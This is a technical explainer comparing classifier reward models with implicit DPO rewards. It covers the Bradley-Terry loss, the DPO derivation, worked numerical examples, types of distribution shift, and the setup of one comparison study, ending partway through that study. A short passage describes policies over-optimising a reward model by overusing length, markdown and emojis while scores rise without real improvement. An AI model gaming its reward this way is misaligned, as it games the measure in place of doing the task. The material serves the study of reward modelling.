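# Bradley-Terry Classifier Reward Models and Implicit DPO Rewards: How Each Generalises Out of Distribution

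## What is being compared, and what does "out of distribution" mean?

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, higher for better answers. Developers use these numbers to improve large language models, because for most requests (a condolence letter, a summary, advice about a rash) no fixed rule can compute how good an answer is. A reward model normally starts as a language model, which developers then train on comparisons in which somebody has marked one answer as better than another.

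Reward models are commonly built in two ways. A classifier reward model is a language model with an added output layer that gives each answer a single score. An implicit reward comes from a language model trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which adjusts the model's own probabilities to fit comparisons between answers. Its score reflects how much training has changed an answer's probability. Both can learn from the same comparisons with the same loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. However, they often rank unfamiliar answers differently, and the implicit reward is often less accurate.

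### Preference data and its uses

Each record of preference data holds a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Suppose the prompt is "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" The chosen answer is "Blot the stain, then soak the shirt in cold water with a little dish soap." The rejected answer is "Scrub it hard under hot water." An annotator read both and picked the first. The record doesn't include a grade for either answer or a reason for the choice, so a reward model has to learn what makes an answer good from thousands of these comparisons.

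The annotator may be a person or another language model, and two datasets common in this literature differ on this point. According to *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026), HH-RLHF contains 170,000 human comparisons of dialogue collected by the AI company Anthropic, and UltraFeedback contains 64,000 pairs that OpenAI's model GPT-4 judged.

The best-known use of a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good answers written by people. They then collect comparisons and train a reward model on them. In the last stage, the language model, now called the policy, writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty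 keeps the policy close to the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy's starting version.

Reward models also label new data. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a new preference pair for DPO to train on. Repeating this process is called iterative DPO. After training, a reward model can also choose which answer the user sees, for example by picking the highest-scoring of sixteen answers from a language model. Both uses depend only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on their size, because a larger advantage changes the policy more.

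### Two ways to get a score

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector, called the hidden representation, from everything read so far. Ordinarily, the model's last layer turns this vector into probabilities for the next token. A classifier reward model replaces that layer with a linear head, which scores an answer by taking a weighted sum of the vector's entries after the model has read the whole answer. The blotting answer might score 2.1 and the scrubbing answer 0.4. Only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt is meaningful.

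The implicit reward keeps the last layer and adds nothing. It needs two models, the one that came out of DPO and the reference model from which DPO started, a requirement that *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of reward models, spells out for anyone who wants to score answers this way. Each model assigns the answer a probability, token by token. If DPO has made the blotting answer five times as probable as it was and the scrubbing answer a third as probable, the blotting answer has the higher reward. Raw probability does not decide the matter. A long and unusual answer can be wildly improbable under both models and still earn a high reward, provided DPO has moved it in the right direction. (The formulas follow in the next section.)

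*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls the two kinds of reward model "nearly identical", since they can share the same data, loss and underlying language model and differ only in how the score is computed. This makes a difference in accuracy between them puzzling. The paper abbreviates the classifier to EX-RM and the implicit kind to IM-RM; elsewhere they are called EXRM and DPORM.

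Both methods rest on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, in which every item has a hidden strength and the strengths of two items determine the odds that one beats the other. Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, names food technology, marketing research and sports as the most notable fields for such methods. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people compare pairs of short clips of Atari games and simulated robots. They trained agents on those judgements without access to the true reward function, using feedback on about 0.1% of the agents' interactions. Over the next five years researchers at OpenAI applied the method to language models, and in 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues used it to make them follow instructions. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in May 2023, in a paper subtitled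 "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, also writes that DPO "is learning a reward model at its core", a point he thinks people often miss. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of reward model on the same preference data and compared them systematically on data from elsewhere.

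### Ranking answers is not the same as writing them

DPO produces a single network that can both score answers from other sources and write its own. The dispute over generalisation is about whether its implicit reward ranks answers as well as a classifier does. Whether DPO produces a better policy than reinforcement learning does is a separate question, but people often confuse the two. For example, Xiao and colleagues include a table that rates RLHF "strong" and DPO "weak" at out-of-distribution generalisation, but their explanation starts with what a separate reward model can learn and ends with how a DPO policy performs on unfamiliar prompts.

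He and colleagues found that a model can get better at ranking answers while getting worse at producing them. They trained a model with DPO on HH-RLHF and tracked it as it moved away from its reference model. Its accuracy at ranking held-out pairs kept improving, but its win rate, the share of its own answers that a judge preferred to the reference model's, rose and then fell.

On the policy question, the evidence mildly favours reinforcement learning. Lambert reads the reports as putting DPO "a hair behind". *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the mathematics, includes a comparison in which PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, won 42 times and DPO 30 times, with 28 ties. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes attempts to update a policy without a reward model, none of which were competitive with the same team's online algorithm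 that had one. But He and colleagues found that neither family won consistently. DPO had a higher win rate than PPO on HH-RLHF (84.3% against 80.9%) and a lower one after training on UltraFeedback (69.1% against 72.5%).

None of these comparisons can settle which reward ranks better, because the methods differ in more than their rewards. Reinforcement learning trains on answers the current policy has just written, while ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set of answers from earlier or other models. Lambert counts this difference among the main suspected reasons for DPO's lower ceiling. One policy could therefore outperform the other even if the two rewards ranked every pair identically. A better reward also may not produce an equally better policy. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model against an improved judge, but the judge's ranking advantage applied to only a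 minority of the training updates, and only part of the improvement in the reward carried over to the policy.

### Ranking accuracy

The usual measure of how well a reward ranks answers is ranking accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half a correct ranking, so if 700 of 1,000 pairs are ranked correctly, 20 are tied and 280 are reversed, the accuracy is 71%. Random guessing gives 50% on average. Accuracy well below 50% means the reward systematically favours the answers people rejected, which does happen under some kinds of distribution shift.

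Accuracy suits this comparison because it uses only the order of two scores, so it doesn't matter that a classifier's scores and an implicit reward are on unrelated scales. But it treats small and large errors alike, and it ignores the reward margin, the distance between the two scores, which matters for reinforcement learning. The labels record annotators' choices rather than true quality, so a reward model with perfect accuracy would reproduce the annotators' mistakes. Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy is only one of the things that make a reward model effective.

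### Four kinds of shift

Test pairs are in distribution when they come from the same source as the training pairs, usually a held-out slice, and out of distribution when they come from anywhere else. The two rewards behave differently on some kinds of out-of-distribution pairs, so the kinds need separate names. Suppose a reward model was trained on household questions like the one about the shirt, all answered by one chatbot.

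Under *prompt shift*, the questions come from a new source, such as a gardening forum. Under *response shift*, the questions stay the same but a different writer answers them, such as a newer chatbot. Lin and colleagues tested each separately. For prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, which the same annotators had judged. For response shift, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts, had two versions of the language model Llama 3 write new answers, and had GPT-4 choose between them. In their other tests, they trained on one dataset and tested on five different ones, so prompts and answers changed at once.

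Razin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift. A *token-level shift* keeps an answer's meaning but changes its words. For example, "Dab at the mark, then leave the garment in cool water with some washing-up liquid" gives the same advice as the chosen answer about the shirt in largely different tokens, and a French translation would differ even more. To produce this shift on real data, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase every answer in the UltraFeedback test set or translate it into French or Spanish. A *domain shift* changes the kind of task. For example, the reward model trained on laundry advice now has to distinguish a correct solution of a quadratic equation from a wrong one. In their experiments, they trained reward models on general chat and tested them on mathematics and code.

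The four kinds of shift overlap. A paraphrase is a response shift that preserves meaning, and a move from chat to mathematics changes both prompts and answers. The kind of shift also depends on the training data. The mathematics problems in RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, are a domain shift for a reward model trained on chat. Razin and colleagues class the same problems as a token-level shift for a model trained on RewardMATH, another collection of mathematics problems. Saying that a reward model "generalises badly out of distribution" is therefore incomplete without specifying both the training data and the test data.

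### Why shift is routine

A reward model routinely has to score answers unlike those it was trained on. Its training pairs come from the models that were available when annotators compared the answers. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy in whatever direction raises the score. If numbered steps score slightly better than plain sentences, after enough updates the policy writes numbered steps everywhere, at a length and density that no annotator compared. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists length, markdown formatting and emojis among the surface features that policies come to overuse in this way.

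*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the error in the policy's average reward by the product of the reward model's root-mean-square error on its own training distribution and a coverage coefficient. The coefficient equals 1 when the policy's prompts and answers are distributed like the training data, and grows as the two distributions separate. With a root-mean-square error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a coefficient of 4, the average reward could be wrong by as much as 0.2, even though the reward model has not changed. The coefficient is at most the product of a prompt part and a policy part, so prompt shift and response shift can compound. The actual error may be far smaller than the bound, and the bound does not cover a policy that writes answers with zero probability under the training distribution. Because the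 bound does not account for how a model computes its score, it cannot be used to predict whether a classifier or an implicit reward will degrade faster.

Iterative DPO also faces both forms of this difficulty at once. Lin and colleagues point out that the policy changes from round to round, and that the prompts for later rounds usually come from a different dataset than the one used to train the reward model.

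A policy can drift away from the reward model's training data without visibly failing. When He and colleagues ran the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO on HH-RLHF, the learned reward and the win rate rose together for as long as they measured. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* reports a similar result on tasks with an answer key, where the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy over 100 training steps and 25,600 sampled answers. Both runs were short, though, and the second used a reward designed for calibration. For ordinary reward models trained once with the Bradley-Terry loss, *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising but the answers stop improving, as the usual problem once a policy moves beyond the training data. Collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model at every step would remove much of the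 mismatch, but Huang and colleagues consider full retraining at each iteration too resource-intensive to be practical. The same fixed model therefore often continues to score answers that look less and less like its training data.

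## How does each model turn preferences into a reward?

Classifier reward models and implicit DPO rewards both use the Bradley-Terry model to learn numerical rewards from annotators' choices. The model converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that an annotator picks one over the other. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

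### From choices to a loss

Let $x$ be a prompt, $y^+$ the chosen answer, $y^-$ the rejected answer, and $r(x,y)$ the score of an answer $y$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Each extra point of difference multiplies the odds by $e$, or about 2.7.

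Nobody knows the scores in advance. The standard way to estimate them is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If annotators made $N$ independent choices, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of $N$ sigmoid terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns a quantity to maximise into a loss to minimise. Dividing by $N$ gives the average loss per pair:

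$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

The Bradley-Terry model is logistic regression, the usual statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, applied to differences between scores. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) traces the idea to a 1973 paper by Springall, who assumed that an item's score is a weighted sum of its measured properties. Fitting the weights is then logistic regression on the difference between two items' properties.

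Reward models need this regression version because their data is sparse. In the classical setting, every item is compared many times, so the analyst can estimate a separate score for each. Sun and colleagues give the example of a public chatbot ranking that covered 130 language models with more than 1.7 million comparisons. A preference dataset usually compares each answer only once, with one other answer. That is too little data to estimate a separate score for every answer, and such scores would be useless for a new answer. A reward model therefore has to compute the score from the text. The Bradley-Terry model does not restrict how it does this, so two reward models can fit the same comparisons and score other answers differently.

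Suppose that, partway through training, a reward model scores the blotting answer from the shirt example 2.0 and the scrubbing answer 0.9. The difference is 1.1, so the model assigns a probability of $\sigma(1.1) \approx 0.75$ to the annotator's choice. The loss on this pair is $-\log \sigma(1.1) \approx 0.287$.

Training reduces the loss by following its gradient, the direction in which small changes to the model's parameters raise the loss fastest, and stepping the opposite way. Since the derivative of $\log\sigma(z)$ is $1-\sigma(z)$, which equals $\sigma(-z)$, the gradient for one pair is

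$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\,\sigma\big(r(x,y^-) - r(x,y^+)\big)\,\big(\nabla r(x,y^+) - \nabla r(x,y^-)\big)$$

The bracket on the right raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected one's. The sigmoid in front weights the gradient by the probability that the model currently assigns to the wrong choice, which is 0.25 in the example. If the two scores were swapped, the weight would be 0.75, and the pair would change the parameters three times as much.

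| Chosen score minus rejected score | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | 0.25 | 1.387 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.287 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The weight shrinks as a pair becomes easier but never reaches zero. A single recorded choice provides no evidence that the gap should stop growing, so the pair's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. In practice, the length of training and the limits of the network determine how large the scores become.

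### Scores are comparable only within a prompt

The loss contains only differences between two answers to the same prompt. Adding any quantity $f(x)$ that depends on the prompt but not on the answer therefore has no effect:

$$\big(r(x,y^+) + f(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y^-) + f(x)\big) = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$$

Scores of 12.0 and 10.9 give the same probability, loss and gradient weight as 2.0 and 0.9. The added constant can be different for every prompt, so a reward model could add 10 to all its scores for laundry questions, subtract 40 from those for quadratic equations, and fit the data exactly as well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a constant for each prompt. It proves that equivalent functions imply the same preferences and the same best policy in RLHF.

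Statisticians have long resolved the same ambiguity by adding a constraint that fixes the constant. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) recommends making the scores of all compared items sum to zero, because this minimises the total variance of the estimates. Rafailov and colleagues describe a similar practice in RLHF, where developers shift rewards to average zero to make reinforcement learning less noisy. Neither convention adds information about which of two prompts received the better answer.

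This limits the use of a single score. If the blotting answer scores 2.0 and a solution to a quadratic equation scores 3.5, it doesn't follow that the solution is better. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that if annotators only compare chat answers with chat answers and code with code, the data gives no basis for comparing scores across the two domains. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) adds that developers have no trustworthy threshold above which an answer counts as good enough. For uses that need one, such as blocking unsafe answers, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step that converts scores into probabilities.

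Multiplying the scores does change the loss. For example, doubling scores of 2.0 and 0.9 increases their difference from 1.1 to 2.2 and raises the preference probability from 0.75 to 0.90. The answers stay in the same order, so ranking accuracy doesn't change.

### What the Bradley-Terry model assumes

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that one number captures everything relevant about an answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an answer can be safe but unhelpful, and a single score has to trade one quality against the other. An answer's score also can't depend on which alternative the annotator compared it with. The model has no outcome for a tie, so an annotator who finds two answers equally good still has to pick one.

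A single score also makes preferences transitive. If annotators tend to prefer A to B and B to C, the model predicts that they tend to prefer A to C. It also fixes how strong that preference is, because score differences add. If A beats B with probability 0.75 and B beats C with probability 0.75, then A must beat C with probability 0.90. Real annotators can violate this. Suppose most of them prefer A to B for its tone, B to C for its accuracy and C to A for its brevity, by equal majorities. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts a probability of 0.5 for each comparison.

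Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions about annotators that would justify the sigmoid, which statisticians call the logistic link. Every answer has a fixed true value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each value and picks the answer with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases has a standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, the Bradley-Terry formula follows exactly. If the difference is normally distributed, the result is instead a model that Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. Sun and colleagues attribute the preference for the logistic version to a better empirical fit and easier mathematics.

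*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* derives the same formula by treating the quality of each answer as a random variable whose distribution has a single peak and a fixed shape. Such a distribution can't represent an answer that half the annotators love and half hate. A trained reward model would give that answer a middling score, the same as an answer that everyone finds mediocre.

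Classifier reward models and implicit rewards share all of these assumptions when they train with the Bradley-Terry loss. If annotators' preferences are cyclic or differ between groups, both models misrepresent them, so the assumptions alone give no reason to expect one to generalise better than the other. The two models compute $r(x,y)$ with different functions, which could make them generalise differently.

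### The classifier's score

A language model's output layer is a table of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a row by the hidden representation gives that token's raw score, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that sum to 1.

A classifier reward model discards this table and keeps a single row. Razin and colleagues write its score as

$$r_{\text{classifier}}(x,y) = u \cdot h_{x,y}$$

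where $h_{x,y}$ is the hidden representation after the model has read the prompt and the complete answer, and $u$ is the linear head, a vector of the same length. For a model with 4,096-entry vectors and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the change replaces an output layer of about 524 million weights with one of 4,096. Some developers use a small neural network instead of a single row, but the linear version is standard in the comparisons with DPO.

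For example, let the head be $u = (0.4,\ 0.2,\ 1.0)$. If the blotting answer has the representation $(0.5,\ -1.0,\ 2.0)$, its score is $0.2 - 0.2 + 2.0 = 2.0$. If the scrubbing answer has $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.6)$, its score is $0.2 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.9$. The first entry is the same for both answers, so it doesn't affect the difference in scores. The logistic regression uses only the difference between the two representations, $(0,\ -1.5,\ 1.4)$, as its features.

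One training step moves $u$ along that vector difference by an amount proportional to the gradient weight. With a weight of 0.25 and a learning rate of 0.1, the head becomes $(0.4,\ 0.1625,\ 1.035)$, the gap grows from 1.1 to about 1.21, and the preference probability rises from 0.75 to 0.77. Every other answer uses the same head, so its score changes too, by an amount that depends on the dot product of its representation and the vector difference.

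The example keeps the hidden representations fixed. In ordinary training, the network that produces them also changes, so the model can learn new features as well as reweight old ones. Developers usually start from a language model already fine-tuned on good answers, so the head begins with features from a model that can hold a conversation.

### Deriving the implicit reward

DPO starts from the objective of the reinforcement learning stage in RLHF, solves it analytically, and derives the reward from the solution. The derivation here follows the same order as Lambert's *Lecture 6*, which shows the algebra line by line.

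Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that a policy answers prompt $x$ with $y$, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the same probability for the reference model. Both depend on the prompt, but the symbols leave it out to keep the formulas short. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

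The first term is the average reward of the answers the policy writes. The second is the penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference model. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ over the policy's own answers, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the smaller it is, the further the policy can move from the reference model to increase its reward.

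Both terms are averages over the same answers, so they combine into one. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left( \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y) \right) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left( \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}} \right)$$

The expression on the right looks like another KL divergence, this time between the policy and the reference model reweighted by reward. But the reweighted values don't sum to 1 over all possible answers, so they aren't yet probabilities. Dividing them by their sum fixes this:

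$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \qquad\qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is at its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1.

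This solution is of little direct use, because nobody can compute $Z(x)$. The sum runs over every possible answer, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{100}$ answers of just twenty tokens. Rafailov and colleagues made progress by turning the equation around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

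The awkward term depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model ignores anything that depends only on the prompt. When two answers to one prompt go into the preference formula, $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both scores and cancels. Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ with a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ then gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left( \log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)} \right) \right)$$

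Here the average runs over the preference pairs. This is the same Bradley-Terry loss as before, with the implicit reward in place of the classifier's score:

$$r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

DPO's normalising terms cancel only if both answers belong to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in that restriction and propose asking annotators to compare answers to different prompts as well. A classifier could train on such pairs with the same loss. DPO's derivation would no longer hold, because the two prompts have different normalising terms that would not cancel.

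### A check with two answers

$Z(x)$ is easy to compute when there are only two possible answers. Suppose the reference model gives the blotting answer a probability of 0.2 and the scrubbing answer 0.8, their true rewards are 2.0 and 0.9, and $\beta = 1$. Multiplying each probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ gives 1.478 and 1.968, which sum to $Z(x) = 3.446$. Dividing each product by $Z(x)$ gives the best policy, with probabilities of 0.43 and 0.57.

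Computing the rewards from these probabilities gives $\log(0.43/0.2) = 0.76$ for the blotting answer and $\log(0.57/0.8) = -0.34$ for the scrubbing answer. Both are lower than the original scores by $\log Z(x)$, which is 1.24, so the difference between them is still 1.1.

The best policy in this example still writes the worse answer more often than the better one. The implicit reward ranks the pair correctly because it measures how each answer's probability changed relative to the reference model, and the blotting answer became more likely while the scrubbing answer became less likely. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticise DPO as a training method based on cases like this, where a policy has the right relative preferences but the wrong absolute ones. For a reward model, the relative preference is what matters. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best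 policy would also write the better answer more often, because the reward difference of 1.1 would multiply the odds in favour of blotting by $e^{11}$, or about 60,000, easily outweighing the reference model's preference for scrubbing.

### Is the implicit reward a restriction?

The derivation describes an optimal policy, which a trained network only approximates. But the network doesn't need to be optimal to have an implicit reward, because any language model paired with a reference model defines one. DPO trains this reward as a Bradley-Terry model.

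Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, as long as the reference model gives every answer some probability, every reward function is equivalent to exactly one function of the form $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$. If a classifier can express a ranking of answers, some probability distribution therefore expresses the same ranking. However, the theorem allows any distribution and does not determine which one a real network reaches after training on a limited number of pairs, so two models that can represent the same rankings may still learn different ones.

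The theorem does show that a classifier's scores for a prompt can all shift by the same amount, while implicit rewards can't, because the policy's probabilities must sum to 1. An implicit reward of zero means that training left the answer's probability unchanged. This doesn't make implicit rewards comparable measures of quality between prompts, because the zero depends on the reference model's usual answers to each prompt. A fairly good answer can have a negative reward if those usual answers were better.

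### A worked DPO example

Real answers have tiny probabilities, so developers work with their logarithms. Suppose the policy gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the reference model gives it −45. For the rejected answer, the values are −52 and −50. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are

$$0.1 \times (-40 + 45) = 0.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1 \times (-52 + 50) = -0.2$$

The difference is 0.7, the preference probability is $\sigma(0.7) = 0.668$, and the loss is 0.403. Training has made the chosen answer $e^5$, or about 148, times as probable as it was, and the rejected answer about a seventh as probable.

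Different log-probabilities can give the same loss. If the policy's log-probabilities were −47 and −59, the rewards would be −0.2 and −0.9. The difference would again be 0.7, but the chosen answer would be less probable than before training. Lambert warns about this in the lecture. It affects the answers the policy writes, but not how the reward ranks this pair.

At the start of DPO, the policy and the reference model are identical. Every implicit reward is therefore zero, every pair has a preference probability of 0.5, and every loss is 0.693. From there, the gradient for one pair is

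$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\, \sigma\big(r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y^-) - r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y^+)\big)\, \big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^-)\big)$$

DPO's gradient weight has the same form as the classifier's, and in the worked example it is 0.332, but it pushes apart the log-probabilities of two specific texts instead of two scores. Rafailov and colleagues found that the weight is important in practice. When they used a simpler method that raised and lowered the log-probabilities without it, the model degenerated, and some of its summaries of Reddit posts consisted mostly of the word "when".

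$\beta$ determines how far the policy's probabilities have to move from the reference model's. To reach the preference probability of 0.75 from the classifier example, the implicit rewards must differ by 1.1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original paper, the two log-ratios must then differ by 11. With the value of 0.03 that Lin and colleagues used, they must differ by about 37. A lower $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move much further from the reference model before the gradient weight becomes small. After training, $\beta$ only scales the implicit rewards, so changing it can't alter the order of any two answers.

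### The implicit reward as a sum over tokens

An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the implicit reward also splits into one term per token:

$$r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y) = \beta \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_k \mid y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid y_{<k})}$$

Here $y_k$ is the token at position $k$, $y_{<k}$ is the prompt and all the answer's tokens before $y_k$, and $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer. In the worked example, the chosen answer gained 5 in log-probability. Perhaps 3.0 of this came from the opening word "Blot", 1.4 from "cold", and 0.6 from the other tokens combined. With $\beta = 0.1$, these contribute 0.30, 0.14 and 0.06 to the total reward of 0.5.

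Although the annotator gave no such token-by-token breakdown, *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites evidence that DPO learns, to some extent, to concentrate the reward on the tokens that matter. This is why some developers use the terms to grade individual steps of an answer. The allocation changes during training, though. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked the size of each token's term and found that the overall ranking of tokens moved steadily closer to its final order, but the top fifth of tokens at earlier points overlapped only partly with the top fifth at the end.

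There is also a mathematical reason to be cautious about reading a term as the value of its token. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) rederives DPO by treating each token as a separate decision. In this version, the ideal policy's term for a token equals the reward for that token plus the resulting change in expected future reward. If "Blot" makes a good answer much more likely, its term is large even though all the useful advice comes later. Over the whole answer, these changes cancel, apart from the expected future reward at the start. That starting value depends only on the prompt, so it drops out of any comparison between two answers to the same prompt, as $\beta \log Z(x)$ did.

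The classifier applies its head to one vector, so the exact words affect the score only through that vector. For each token, the implicit reward runs the preceding vector through the full output layer and takes the probability of that token. If a paraphrase replaces "Blot" with "Dab", the reward contains a term for "Dab" instead of "Blot", and training on the original pair may never have raised that term.

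### What the two models share and where they differ

Because the implicit reward needs a reference model, scoring a new answer takes a pass through two networks. During DPO training, developers can avoid keeping both in memory by computing the reference model's log-probabilities for the whole dataset in advance, as Lambert describes. This halves peak memory use, but it doesn't help with answers a policy has just written, because they couldn't be scored in advance. A classifier needs only one pass, but it can't write answers because it lacks the language model's output layer.

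| | Classifier reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| **The same in both** | | |
| Training data | Pairs of chosen and rejected answers | Pairs of chosen and rejected answers |
| Loss | Bradley-Terry | Bradley-Terry |
| Base model | A pretrained language model | The same language model |
| **Different** | | |
| How the score is read out | Weighted sum of the entries of the final hidden representation | β times the change in log-probability, summed over the answer's tokens |
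| Output layer | One row of weights | One row for every token in the vocabulary |
| Meaning of a zero score | None | Training left the answer's probability unchanged |
| Models needed at scoring time | One | Two: the trained policy and the reference model |
| Ability to write answers | No | Yes |

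## How large is the gap when data and base model are the same?

In 2024, Lin and colleagues trained both rewards on the same preference pairs, starting from the same base models. On held-out pairs from the training source, the two rewards were equally accurate on average. On pairs from other sources, the implicit reward was about three percentage points less accurate than the classifier reward. Later researchers have tried to explain this result.

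### The design

Lin and colleagues started from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, three language models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters that could already follow instructions. They trained each model on each of three preference datasets, once as a classifier and once with DPO. They ran every combination with three random seeds, which vary chance elements of training such as the order of the examples, for a total of 54 training runs.

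Every reward model was tested on a held-out slice of its own dataset and on five other datasets. Two of the five were training sets for the other runs, and the remaining three were used only for testing.

| Dataset | Contents | Size | Who picked the better answer | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Answers by several language models to prompts from many collections | 340,000 | GPT-4 | Training and testing |
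| Chatbot Arena | Conversations in which a user compared two chatbots | 22,000 | People | Training and testing |
| HH-RLHF | Conversations of several turns with Anthropic's Claude | 115,000 | People | Training and testing |
| Nectar | Answers by models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral AI | 365,000 | GPT-4 | Testing |
| WebGPT | Answers to questions from the "Explain Like I'm Five" forum on Reddit | 13,000 | People | Testing |
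| Summarisation | Summaries of Reddit posts and news articles | 92,000 | People | Testing |

(He and colleagues counted only 64,000 pairs in UltraFeedback. The larger figure probably comes from pairing the several answers to each prompt in more than one way.)

Moving from one of these datasets to another changes the prompts and answers, and often the judge. A model trained on UltraFeedback learns GPT-4's preferences, but human annotators labelled HH-RLHF. Some of the model's errors on HH-RLHF are therefore disagreements between GPT-4 and the annotators, which no reward model could avoid. These disagreements lower the accuracy of both the classifier reward and the implicit DPO reward, so the difference between their accuracies is more informative than either accuracy alone.

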